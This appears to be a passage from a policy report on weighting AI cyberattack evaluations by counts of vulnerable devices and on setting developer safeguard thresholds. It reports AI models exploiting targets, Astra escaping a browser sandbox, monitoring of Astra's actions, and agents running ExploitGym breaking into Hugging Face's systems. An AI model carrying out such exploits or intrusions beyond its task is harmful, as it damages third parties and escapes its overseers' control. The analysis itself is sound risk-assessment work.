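Suppose a tester weights two classes only by the number of systems in each, using the roughly 134,000 industrial hosts that Censys found online and 3 billion browsers. The browser figure is illustrative, but browsers run on billions of devices. The industrial hosts would get less than 0.005% of the weight, so being able to exploit all of them would barely raise a model's score.

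For the two classes to have equal weight, each industrial host would have to count as about 22,000 browsers. It would if attackers were 100 times as likely to try an industrial host and each success did about 220 times as much harm. Such a ratio is plausible for a controller that runs a city's water supply, but probably not for one that runs a greenhouse. Since scans often cannot distinguish the two, the average harm for the whole class is very uncertain.

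Accounting for patch delays narrows the gap between the two classes but does not close it. Suppose users patch half of the remaining unpatched browsers every seven days, nobody patches the industrial hosts, and attackers have an exploit for one flaw in each class after a day. Over a year, the average browser is exposed for about 9.6 days, while an industrial host is exposed for all 365. If the tester counts system-days instead of systems, the industrial hosts get 0.17% of the weight. Each host would still have to count as about 590 browsers for the two classes to have equal weight.

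Counts can also mislead when attackers have more potential victims than they can handle. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. It estimates that about ten criminal groups of one type each make about 200 attempts a year, or 2,000 in total. The groups' working time limits this number, since there are tens of millions of such companies worldwide and many patch slowly.

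If the number of vulnerable companies doubled, these groups would still make about 2,000 attempts, so each company would be half as likely to face one. *N* would double, *e* would halve, and the weight would stay the same. A tester with a good estimate of the total attempts on a class can therefore use it in place of *N* × *e*.

Data on the installed base matter more when attackers try nearly everything they can reach, as in the FortiGate campaign, or when records of attacks are poor, as they are for industrial controllers. These data could also become more important if AI agents carry out most of each attack, because the number of reachable systems may then limit attacks more than the attackers' time does.

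### The ExploitGym results under two mixes

Results on the 520 ordinary programs in ExploitGym show how much the mix of targets affects real models' scores. Wang and colleagues tested models on these programs with protections off and reran the successes with protections on, so the two success rates can approximate those on unprotected and hardened targets. In the table, *e* and *c* are assumed to be the same for both classes, so the weight of unprotected targets equals their share of the installed base.

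| Model | Success on unprotected targets | Success on hardened targets | Score if 10% are unprotected | Score if 90% are unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 20.6% | 4.8% | 6.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.7% | 1.9% | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 0% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 5%. If 10% of the installed base is unprotected, Mythos Preview would need the safeguards but GPT-5.4 would not. If 90% is unprotected, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would all need them.

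A tester may not need the exact share of unprotected systems to decide whether a model exceeds the 5% limit. GPT-5.4 reaches the limit when unprotected targets carry two-thirds of the weight, GPT-5.5 when they carry 26%, and Mythos Preview when they carry about 1%. Opus 4.6 would stay below the limit even if every target were unprotected. If the evidence puts the unprotected share between 30% and 60%, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview exceed the limit, and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 do not.

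The assumption of equal attack rates can also change the result. If 10% of systems are unprotected but attackers are five times as likely to attack each of them as each protected system, the unprotected systems get 36% of the weight. GPT-5.5's score then rises from 3.1% to 6.1%, above the limit.

The choice of mix matters more than the number of tasks. If the 520 tasks were a random sample of flaws, the standard error of Mythos Preview's 19.0% would be about 1.6 percentage points, while changing the mix moves its score by 12.6 points. The number of tasks also matters for GPT-5.4, because the 95% range around its 6.6% runs from about 4.6% to 8.6% and includes the limit.

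The real uncertainty is larger, partly because the team reran only the tasks that models had already solved. If Mythos Preview had solved 40 tasks instead of 25 in a full run with protections on, its score would rise from 6.4% to 9.0% on the mostly hardened mix, but only from 19.0% to 19.3% on the mostly unprotected one.

These scores measure success on a particular collection of flaws. Wang and colleagues do not have a known exploit for every task, and some flaws may be impossible to exploit. If 100 of the 520 were impossible, Mythos Preview's success rate on the remaining unprotected targets would be 25.5% instead of 20.6%. A 5% limit on this collection would therefore be stricter or looser on another. The team also did not measure how often attackers would succeed without AI, so the results cannot be used to calculate the harm AI adds.

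### How many tasks to run in each class

A class's weight can differ from its share of the tasks. For example, a tester can run 50 hardened and 50 unprotected tasks, calculate a success rate for each class, and then average the two rates with 90% of the weight on unprotected targets. Dividing total successes by all 100 tasks would wrongly weight the classes equally. At Mythos Preview's success rates, it would give 12.7% instead of 19.0%.

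The number of tasks in each class affects only how precise the score is. If *w* is the weight of a class, *n* is its number of tasks and *S* is the standard deviation of its results, then

variance of the score = sum over all classes of *w*² × *S*² ÷ *n*.

For tasks that a model either solves or fails, *S* is the square root of *p* × (1 − *p*). *S* is largest when the model solves half the tasks and zero when the model solves all or none of them.

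For a fixed total number of tasks, the variance is lowest when *n* is proportional to *w* × *S*. This rule is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. Adding one task to a class lowers the variance by about *w*² × *S*² ÷ *n*². If that reduction differed between two classes, the tester could lower the variance further by moving a task from one to the other. At the best allocation, the reduction is therefore the same in every class, which makes *n* proportional to *w* × *S*.

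*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares Neyman allocation with proportional allocation, in which *n* depends only on *w*. Neyman allocation can give a more precise score, but the tester must first estimate *S*, so proportional allocation is a reasonable choice for a model that nobody has tested.

For Mythos Preview, *S* is 0.40 for unprotected targets and 0.21 for hardened ones. If 90% of targets are unprotected, multiplying *S* by the weights gives 0.364 and 0.021, so Neyman allocation assigns only five or six of 100 tasks to hardened targets. The table compares this allocation with others.

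| Unprotected tasks | Hardened tasks | Standard error of the score (points) | Standard error of the hardened success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 6 (Neyman) | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 90 | 10 (proportional) | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 5.2 | 3.0 |

With only six hardened tasks, Mythos Preview would have about a 74% chance of solving none. The overall score would still be fairly accurate, but the tester would learn almost nothing about the model's ability against hardened targets. Setting a minimum of 20 tasks per class nearly halves the error in the success rate on hardened tasks and adds only about 0.2 points to the error in the overall score. With 20 tasks, the chance of no successes is still 37%. The tester would need about 61 tasks for a 95% chance of at least one success.

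Neyman allocation offers little benefit over proportional allocation in this example. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found a larger but still modest benefit on a general-knowledge test, using a smaller model's results to estimate *S* for a larger one. Compared with picking questions at random, proportional allocation reduced the average squared error by about 9%, and approximate Neyman allocation reduced it by about 16%.

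Testers often estimate *S* from a small pilot run. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models, first runs 5% of the questions in each class, then gives more of the remaining questions to classes with more varied results. A pilot this small can underestimate *S* when successes are rare. In a hardened class with 120 tasks, a 5% pilot would contain six tasks. If the model failed all six, the estimate of *S* would be zero, and Neyman allocation would assign no more tasks to the class.

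*TS-Neyman* (2026) avoids this by accounting for the uncertainty in *S*. Before each new task, the algorithm draws a plausible variance for every class and picks the class where another result would reduce the error most. A class with six failures could have a high variance, so it still gets some tasks. A simpler solution is to calculate *S* as if the pilot had included one more success and one more failure, and to keep the minimum.

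When tasks in different classes have different costs, the standard allocation rule is to divide *w* × *S* by the square root of the cost per task. If a task for an unprotected router cost nine times as much as one for a hardened browser, hardened targets would get about 15% of the tasks in this example instead of 5.6%. The weights would not change, because the cost of building a test does not affect the harm an attack would cause.

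### Errors in the inputs

Estimates of *N*, *e* and *c* can be wrong by very different amounts. Repeated scans might establish the number of controllers to within a factor of two. The chance of an attack is harder to estimate, and the harm per attack is harder still. Anterola and colleagues cite 859,532 complaints to the FBI in 2024, with total losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. But these losses cover many kinds of crime and do not show which devices attackers entered. The same paper cites an estimate that cybercrime does $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

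In the three-class example, the table shows what happens when one estimate for industrial controllers changes and everything else stays the same.

| Estimate for controllers | Weight of controllers | Score | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 40% | 9.0% | $4.2 million |
| *N* from 10,000 to 40,000 | 25% to 57% | 8.8% to 9.3% | $2.6 million to $7.4 million |
| *e* from 0.01 to 0.25 | 12% to 77% | 8.5% to 9.6% | $1.6 million to $17 million |
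| *c* from $4,000 to $400,000 | 6% to 87% | 8.4% to 9.8% | $1.3 million to $33 million |

The score barely changes because the model's 10% success rate on controllers is close to its overall score of 9%. A small percentage change in *N* × *e* × *c* changes the score by roughly that percentage multiplied by *w* and by the difference between *p* and the score. The harm from a router attack affects the score much more because the model succeeds on 40% of routers. If *c* for routers ranged from $50 to $5,000, the score would range from 5.9% to 23.7%.

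A score can be stable even when the amount of harm is very uncertain. In the last row of the table, added harm varies by a factor of 25 while the score changes by less than two points. Testers therefore need to calculate one range for the score and another for added harm.

Combining the worst case for every input makes the range too wide. For controllers, the extremes of *N*, *e* and *c* differ from the original values by factors of 2, 5 and 10, so together they would change the product by a factor of 100 in either direction. But if each range is a 90% range, the errors are independent and the logarithm of each input is normally distributed, the 90% range for the product is a factor of about 18 in either direction. Added harm would then range from about $1.2 million to $59 million.

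For less regular ranges, a tester can use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. Murray and colleagues do this with experts' estimates and take all the inputs for each calculation from the same expert, which preserves any links between that expert's answers. For example, an expert who expects many attacks may also expect each one to do less harm.

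The success rates are also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues note that two successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 56%. They propose treating a model as able to complete a cyber range only when the lower end of the interval for its success rate is above zero, so that the result does not depend on one lucky run. With the method they specify, however, the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so a single lucky run would still satisfy the rule.

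### Shared code and double counting

A system can appear in two classes. For example, many exposed Rockwell controllers sit behind mobile modems. Counting such a host as both a modem and a controller would count the harm from some attacks twice. One solution is to assign each host to the class of the device an attacker would have to get past first. If the attacker also needs to exploit the controller, *p* for that class should be the chance of completing both steps.

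Shared code also makes test results less informative than their number suggests. If five routers contain the same faulty component, a model that exploits one may succeed on the others for the same reason. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (average number of tasks per group − 1) × correlation within a group.

ExploitGym's 520 ordinary-program tasks come from 161 projects, an average of 3.2 per project. If results within a project had an illustrative correlation of 0.3 and every project had the same number of tasks, the design effect would be about 1.67, so the 520 tasks would be as informative as about 312 independent ones. Firmware tasks could be even less independent, because different vendors often reuse the same program files. A tester can reduce this overlap by choosing more components and fewer flaws in each.

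*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, points out that expected losses can be added together even when they are related, provided that the analyst counts no loss twice. Shared code therefore does not by itself make the estimate of average harm wrong, but related losses make extreme results more likely. In the three-class example, the model adds $0.5 million of expected harm from routers. If all the routers shared one component, that figure could represent a 95% chance of no added harm and a 5% chance of $10 million. For this reason, *R-BED* recommends a separate stress scenario for the failure of a shared component.

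### Checking whether the result holds up

A tester can check a weighting by changing one choice at a time. The tester can set each input to the low end and then the high end of its range, merge or split classes, and leave out each class in turn. If leaving out one class moves a model's score across the limit, the evidence for that class deserves the most attention.

Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.4 on both unprotected and hardened programs, so it ranks higher under any weighting of the two classes. But whether GPT-5.4's weighted success rate exceeds 5% depends on the weights. Publishing the success rate, number of tasks and weight for each class would let readers check such conclusions and substitute their own weights. It would also help avoid the "premature closure around simplified risk scores" that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against.

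### Published models of AI cyber risk

Several research groups have built models that link AI test results to real-world cyber harm. None of the models examined here appears to use installed-base data to weight attacks or targets.

Google DeepMind's method comes closest to a weighting. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) compare their approach to measuring inflation, with a basket of attack types, such as phishing, ransomware and zero-day attacks, in place of a basket of goods. They measure how much AI could reduce the cost of each stage of an attack. They chose seven attack types with the help of more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and weighted techniques by how common they are in real attacks.

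These weights reflect what attackers do, so they are closer to *N* × *e* than to *N*, which is an advantage over counting devices. However, part of the data describes how known hacking groups used Google's own Gemini models, and attackers who used another model or no AI may have behaved differently. The basket also groups attacks by method rather than by target, so one weight covers very different systems. Its examples of zero-day attacks include both Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment, and an attack on FortiGate firewalls.

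The team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on tasks about avoiding detection but only 6.25% on exploiting flaws. The model is now far out of date, but its results show why the choice of weights matters, since a test weighted mostly toward avoiding detection would have made it look much more capable than one focused on exploits.

The research organization SaferAI has the most detailed approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method, and Murray and colleagues apply it to nine attack scenarios. For each, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the harm per success, first without AI and then with it. To calculate the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and treat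 the attack as successful only if every required step succeeds.

The team used two benchmarks to connect these estimates to AI tests. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Nine security experts considered the hardest task a model could solve and estimated how such a model would change each part of a ransomware attack on a small company. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an earlier pilot study of this approach.

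Language models playing the role of experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios. On the one scenario both groups assessed, the models' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the models' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the models'. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The same caution would apply to a tester who asked a language model for *e* or *c*.

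The benchmarks have also aged. Anterola and colleagues excluded Cybench from their own model in July 2026 because AI systems already solved about 93% of it. Neither benchmark reports separate results for unprotected and hardened devices, so even a perfect expert could not work out *p* for each class from the scores.

SaferAI's model uses some data about potential victims. In the small-company example, Murray and colleagues cite the number of companies worldwide and note that 10% of devices may still lack a patch four months after its release. They use these figures to show that attackers will not run out of victims, not to calculate weights. They estimate 200 attempts per group by combining a limit of 150 based on working time, a figure of 350 based on past attacks, and a figure of 400 based on the income a group would need.

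Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula with newer tests. They multiply attacks per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, so their *N* counts attacks and is equivalent to *N* × *e* here. They judge a model's ability mainly by the share of runs in which it completes The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Their figures imply that unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $67 billion of harm a year, but they chose many of the inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative.

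Data on the number of legacy systems in use could improve that model only if it had separate success rates for those systems. The Last Ones is one network with a fixed starting point. If a tester added a million old routers to the calculation and applied the same success rate to them, the result would be more detailed but would have no more evidence behind it.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers attackers' abilities, their willingness to release a worm, and the damage it would cause. In a pilot survey, experts and forecasters imagined that a quarter of moderately skilled attackers could develop elite exploits. Their median estimate of total yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Installed-base data could be especially useful for worms, because a worm spreads by itself and the number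 of reachable machines with the same flaw limits how far it can spread.

SaferAI's methodology also suggests checking such models against events. If a model predicts ten times as much damage but yearly harm figures show no change, analysts should review it. A tester could do the same for each target class, for example by comparing a predicted rise in router attacks with sensor records. The tester would need separate records of attempts, successful break-ins and losses, because a mismatch alone would not show which of *N*, *e*, *c*, *p* and *b* was wrong.

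## Setting thresholds that take the installed base into account

A developer's thresholds determine which test results lead to safeguards. OpenAI has published the most explicit cyber thresholds, which refer mainly to hardened targets and do not include the number of unprotected systems in use. Developers could add thresholds for unprotected targets and use data on patching and device replacement to decide when to review those thresholds.

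### What current thresholds say about targets

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. Both concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Level | What the model can do | When OpenAI requires safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove limits on the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Before release, with security controls during development |
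| Critical | Find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | During development as well as before release |

The second example under High does not require a hardened target, so a model that found and exploited flaws in old routers by itself might qualify. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) later described High more narrowly, as developing remote zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems" or meaningfully helping with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A model that could only exploit N-days in neglected routers probably wouldn't meet that description.

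OpenAI's reasons for the Critical level include the danger of someone hacking military or industrial systems. But the threshold does not define "hardened" or "critical" systems, or specify how many count as "many".

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI. Of its three cyber tiers, Tier 3 repeats the Critical wording and Tier 2 closely follows High. This framework applies to much smaller harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident.

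Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate compliance framework with its own tiers. It limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber skills, which shows that a developer can restrict a model on those grounds even when its main safety policy has no cyber threshold.

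The EU code requires developers who sign it to set measurable thresholds for each systemic risk they identify, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). They must also consider "model-independent data" when identifying risks, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) explains. Counts of reachable legacy systems would qualify, but a developer could probably meet the requirement with other data.

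METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Every policy in METR's original 2024 review used capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. The number of exposed systems can still affect such a threshold through the threat model, which is the developer's account of who might attack what. The Frontier Model Forum's industry guidance, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), says that a threat model should define which vulnerabilities are in scope and cover attackers from novices to advanced groups. A developer could also list its target classes in the threat model.

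### How OpenAI designated Astra as Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On September 1, after more tests, it designated Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level.

The evidence came from benchmarks, including the two sets of V8 flaws, and from expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system. In the expert-led tests, up to 64 copies of Astra worked in parallel, with access to the source code and standard research tools. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

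Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the mitigations in the version people use, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours. A threshold needs an exact definition of "hardened", since even experts began with a browser build that did not fully qualify.

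Outside testers reached a more cautious result. OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", although Astra exploited zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. The two sets of tests used different targets and possibly different standards, so their results may not conflict.

None of the published exploit evidence names a router or an industrial controller. One benchmark in the system card includes firmware, but it tests whether a model can work out what a program does, not whether the model can exploit it. Irregular's challenges include some hardware, which the card does not identify. Yet OpenAI's threat model for Astra lists disruption of industrial control systems as one of three catastrophic scenarios, alongside a self-spreading exploit and a major intrusion into the financial system.

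The designation led to safeguards both inside the company and for users:

- OpenAI encrypted Astra's weights, restricted its network access and paused internal work that did not meet the new security rules.
- Automated monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimates that such monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.
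- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Only vetted users get the advanced cyber abilities. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a demonstration exploit. With Daybreak Blue, the access programme for defenders, it completed 92%.

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after agents running ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the incident.

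Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still used the 2025 wording for Astra in September, and it does not appear to have released a revised version since.

### The arguments for and against "hardened"

Few people can write a full exploit for a current browser, so a model that can do it gives attackers a scarce skill. Hardened targets are also easier to specify, because testers can all use the maker's latest official release with its default settings, while the firmware of an old router may no longer be available.

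The size of the harm also favours this wording. If each compromised router caused $500 of damage, as in the earlier invented example, attackers would have to compromise two million routers to cause $1 billion of damage, and far more to reach OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A zero-day in a widely used browser or operating system could plausibly do that much damage in one campaign.

OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger also require that it be "net new", meaning that attackers could not cause the same harm with existing tools, such as those of 2021. Attackers could already get into many unprotected devices in 2021 with guessed passwords and public exploits. But the criterion also covers harm at a new scale, at a lower cost or by a new kind of attacker, so cheap attacks by beginners on thousands of neglected devices could count as new even if each break-in uses familiar methods.

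The main problem with relying on hardened targets is that a cheaper model can fail on all of them and still be useful to attackers. GLM-5.2, for example, would probably score near zero on them, yet it solved dozens of ExploitGym tasks cheaply. That result would fall far short of the Critical level.

The High level could cover such models, but its tests do not measure this ability well. OpenAI has retired the two benchmarks it used for High because its models had nearly reached the maximum scores. None of the four public benchmarks that replaced them tests whether a model can exploit a router or controller. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High wording vague and objected to the word "automating", because AI could greatly increase what human attackers can do before it automates their work.

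"Hardened" also comes to describe more difficult targets as makers add mitigations, so a model needs more skill each year to reach the same threshold. This is reasonable for measuring the most advanced abilities, but it makes less sense for legacy devices, which stay as easy to attack as before.

Developers could keep the wording about hardened targets at the Critical level and add separate limits for unprotected targets at the High level. They would still have to work out how to reach one decision from the results for several classes of target.

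### Four designs on the same data

Suppose a tester has results for two models, the powerful and expensive Model A and the small and cheap Model B. The classes have the same weights as in the earlier invented example, with 10% for unprotected routers, 40% for industrial controllers and 50% for patched servers. The first row shows what attackers can do with existing tools.

| | Routers | Controllers | Patched servers | Cost per attempt |
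|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | 35% | 2% | 1% | $70 |
| Model A | 38% | 12% | 10% | $400 |
| Model B | 45% | 3% | 1% | $9 |

The cost per success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, so it includes the cost of failed attempts. The next table applies four possible designs, with invented limits.

| Design | Limit | Existing tools | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weighted score | Above 10% | 4.8% | **13.6%** | 6.2% |
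| A limit for each class | Above 40% for routers, 5% for controllers or 5% for servers | None exceeded | **Controllers and servers** | **Routers** |
| Worst class alone | Above 20% in the class with the highest success rate | **35%** | **38%** | **45%** |
| Cost per success | Below $100 in any class | $200 | $1,050 | **$20** |

Bold type marks a result that would require safeguards. The weighted score restricts only Model A, and the cost limit restricts only Model B. Class limits and the worst-class design both restrict the two models, but existing tools also exceed the worst-class limit, so that design would restrict even models that add nothing to what those tools can do.

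**One weighted score** is simple, but a low result in one class can hide a high one in another. If Model A's developer reduced the model's success on controllers to 2%, the score would fall to 9.6%, just under the limit, but the model would still succeed on a tenth of patched servers. A developer that chose its own weights could bring the score under the limit without changing the model.

**Class limits** prevent such trade-offs, but they depend on how the tester defines the classes. Grouping old routers with a large amount of well-protected network equipment would lower the success rate for the class. Small samples also cause errors. With 20 controller tasks, two successes exceed a 5% limit. Model B, whose true rate is 3%, would have about a 12% chance of exceeding the limit by luck, and Model A would have about a 29% chance of staying within it. Adding classes makes false alarms more likely.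 If a harmless model had a 5% chance of exceeding each limit and the results were independent, it would have a 40% chance of exceeding at least one of ten limits.

A limit based on **the worst class alone** depends too much on the easiest targets. Almost any model could exceed it on a deliberately insecure training system like the ones in VEXAIoT, and a developer could avoid it by leaving that class out. Raising the limit to 40% would clear existing tools, but it would also clear Model A and ignore its abilities on controllers and servers. Subtracting the success rate of existing tools first would help. Each model's largest gain over those tools would then be ten percentage points, on controllers for Model A and on routers for Model B.

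**Cost per success** is the only design here that accounts for Model B's low price. But the result depends on what the tester counts. In *Aftershock*, the cost per exploit was about five times as high when the total included screening and failed attempts. A developer could also raise the measured cost by reporting a high price or using inefficient software around the model. A model can also cross the limit without succeeding more often. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per success was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same price per token.

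A single dollar limit also does not account for how much harm each success causes. Model B barely improves the success rate on controllers, but it cuts the cost of a success from $3,500 to $300. If each break-in does $40,000 of harm, as in the earlier example, an attacker using Model B spends less than a cent per dollar of harm, compared with almost nine cents using existing tools. Neither the 5% limit for controllers nor the $100 cost limit would catch this drop in cost.

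The best choice is probably to combine class limits with a cost limit set relative to existing tools. For example, a developer could require safeguards if a model cuts the cost per success in any class to less than a fifth of its current level. Model B would cross that limit in all three classes. Model A would not cross it in any class, but it would still exceed two of the class limits. The developer could report the weighted score alongside these results as a summary, without basing any decision on it alone.

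Separate limits also let the developer choose safeguards that fit the danger. If a model exceeds only the router limit, it may be enough to let only vetted users request firmware exploits. A model that exceeds the limit for hardened targets may need controls during development, as Astra did.

### When to reopen a threshold

Current review schedules depend mostly on changes to models. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and reviews its governance framework at least once a year. It may skip a report update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed. A serious incident can lead to an earlier update, but the listed reasons do not include slower patching or a change in the number of exposed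 devices.

Such changes can matter even when the model stays the same. Under the method used earlier for the Qualys data, a machine with a listed flaw was exposed for about 70 days in the year after listing in 2025, up about 36% from about 52 days in the 2024 data. If everything else had stayed the same, the harm added by any given model would have risen too. The weighted success rate would not have changed if exposure had risen equally in every class, so reviewers need to look at added harm as well as that rate.

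A useful rule is to reopen a threshold when new data could move a model across it. GPT-5.5's weighted ExploitGym score exceeded the illustrative 5% limit whenever unprotected targets had more than 26% of the weight. Suppose the unprotected share is currently estimated at 30% and every new device is protected. Under the earlier replacement model, that share would fall to 26% in about two years if devices last 15 years, or in about seven months if they last four years. A developer could use those periods to set its review dates, then check them against new surveys.

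Some events should lead to an earlier review:

- **Patch delay.** A class's average exposure rises by, say, a quarter, or AI makes exploits available much sooner after a patch.
- **Device replacement.** A maker ends support for a widely used product. Developers can plan for this because makers often announce the date in advance. They can also plan for CISA's deadlines for federal agencies to remove unsupported edge devices, which fall in February and August 2027.
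- **Mitigation adoption.** A supplier changes the default protections in code that many products share, or an update removes protections, as happened with Ubiquiti's access points in 2017.
- **Attack methods.** Attackers start to exploit a class they had ignored, or a public tool lets them succeed without the model. The first raises the weight of the class, and the second lowers what the model adds.

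A developer should act on evidence of greater danger immediately, but wait for repeated measurements before relaxing a limit. Counts of exposed Niagara systems rose and fell sharply for no known reason, so a developer that relied on a single count could have changed its threshold because of a measurement error.

A forecast that more devices will be protected in the future is a poor reason to relax a limit today. Even if every new device sold from now on were protected, about 88% of unprotected devices with an average life of 15 years would still be in use after two years. Attackers could use a model released today against nearly all of them. The forecast is useful for planning when to relax the limit, provided later surveys show that the devices were actually replaced.

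Strict limits hinder defenders, who also need to test old equipment. Astra's results with ordinary access suggest that safeguards can block nearly all demonstration exploits, including those an equipment owner might want. Vetted access reduces this problem, but a small water utility may lack the staff to apply for it or to use the model. Developers should therefore also review a limit when they find that many legitimate users cannot get access.

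### Open-weight models

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can tighten its filters or withdraw the model if attackers misuse it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives this as a reason to consider cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for such models, since people would probably notice small attacks before large ones occurred. The argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

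The life of the devices matters much more when a model's weights are public. Suppose 1,000 unprotected devices have an average remaining life of 15 years, and their owners replace them with protected ones. If the developer withdraws the model after a year, attackers will have had it for about 970 device-years (a device-year is one device in use for one year). If the weights are public, the total is 15,000 device-years, more than 15 times as many. For devices that last four years, permanent release multiplies the total by only about 4.5.

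The strongest counterargument is that another developer might soon release a similar open-weight model anyway. If that would have happened six months later, the first release adds only about 490 device-years of access for attackers. The figure for a real release could be anywhere between 490 and 15,000 device-years, depending on what other developers do. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind leading closed models, which makes a short gap between releases plausible. But if every developer assumes that someone else will release a similar model soon, none of them has a reason to wait.

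An open-weight release can also lead to weaker safeguards on other models. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would have to judge that overall risk did not meaningfully increase, announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Limits for open-weight models should therefore apply to what the model can do without safeguards, and testers should allow for improvements after release. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing weights is a reason for a new assessment, and testers should fine-tune the model as an attacker might. Better software can also raise a model's score, as it did when GLM-5.2 went from solving 39 ExploitGym tasks to solving 79. A developer could require results well below the limit, or offer the model only through its own service at first and watch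 for misuse before publishing the weights.

These limits would matter most for models like the invented Model B, which would pass a test on hardened targets and be cheap to run against old devices. But company policies may not cover such models. METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with published safety policies did not include Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2.
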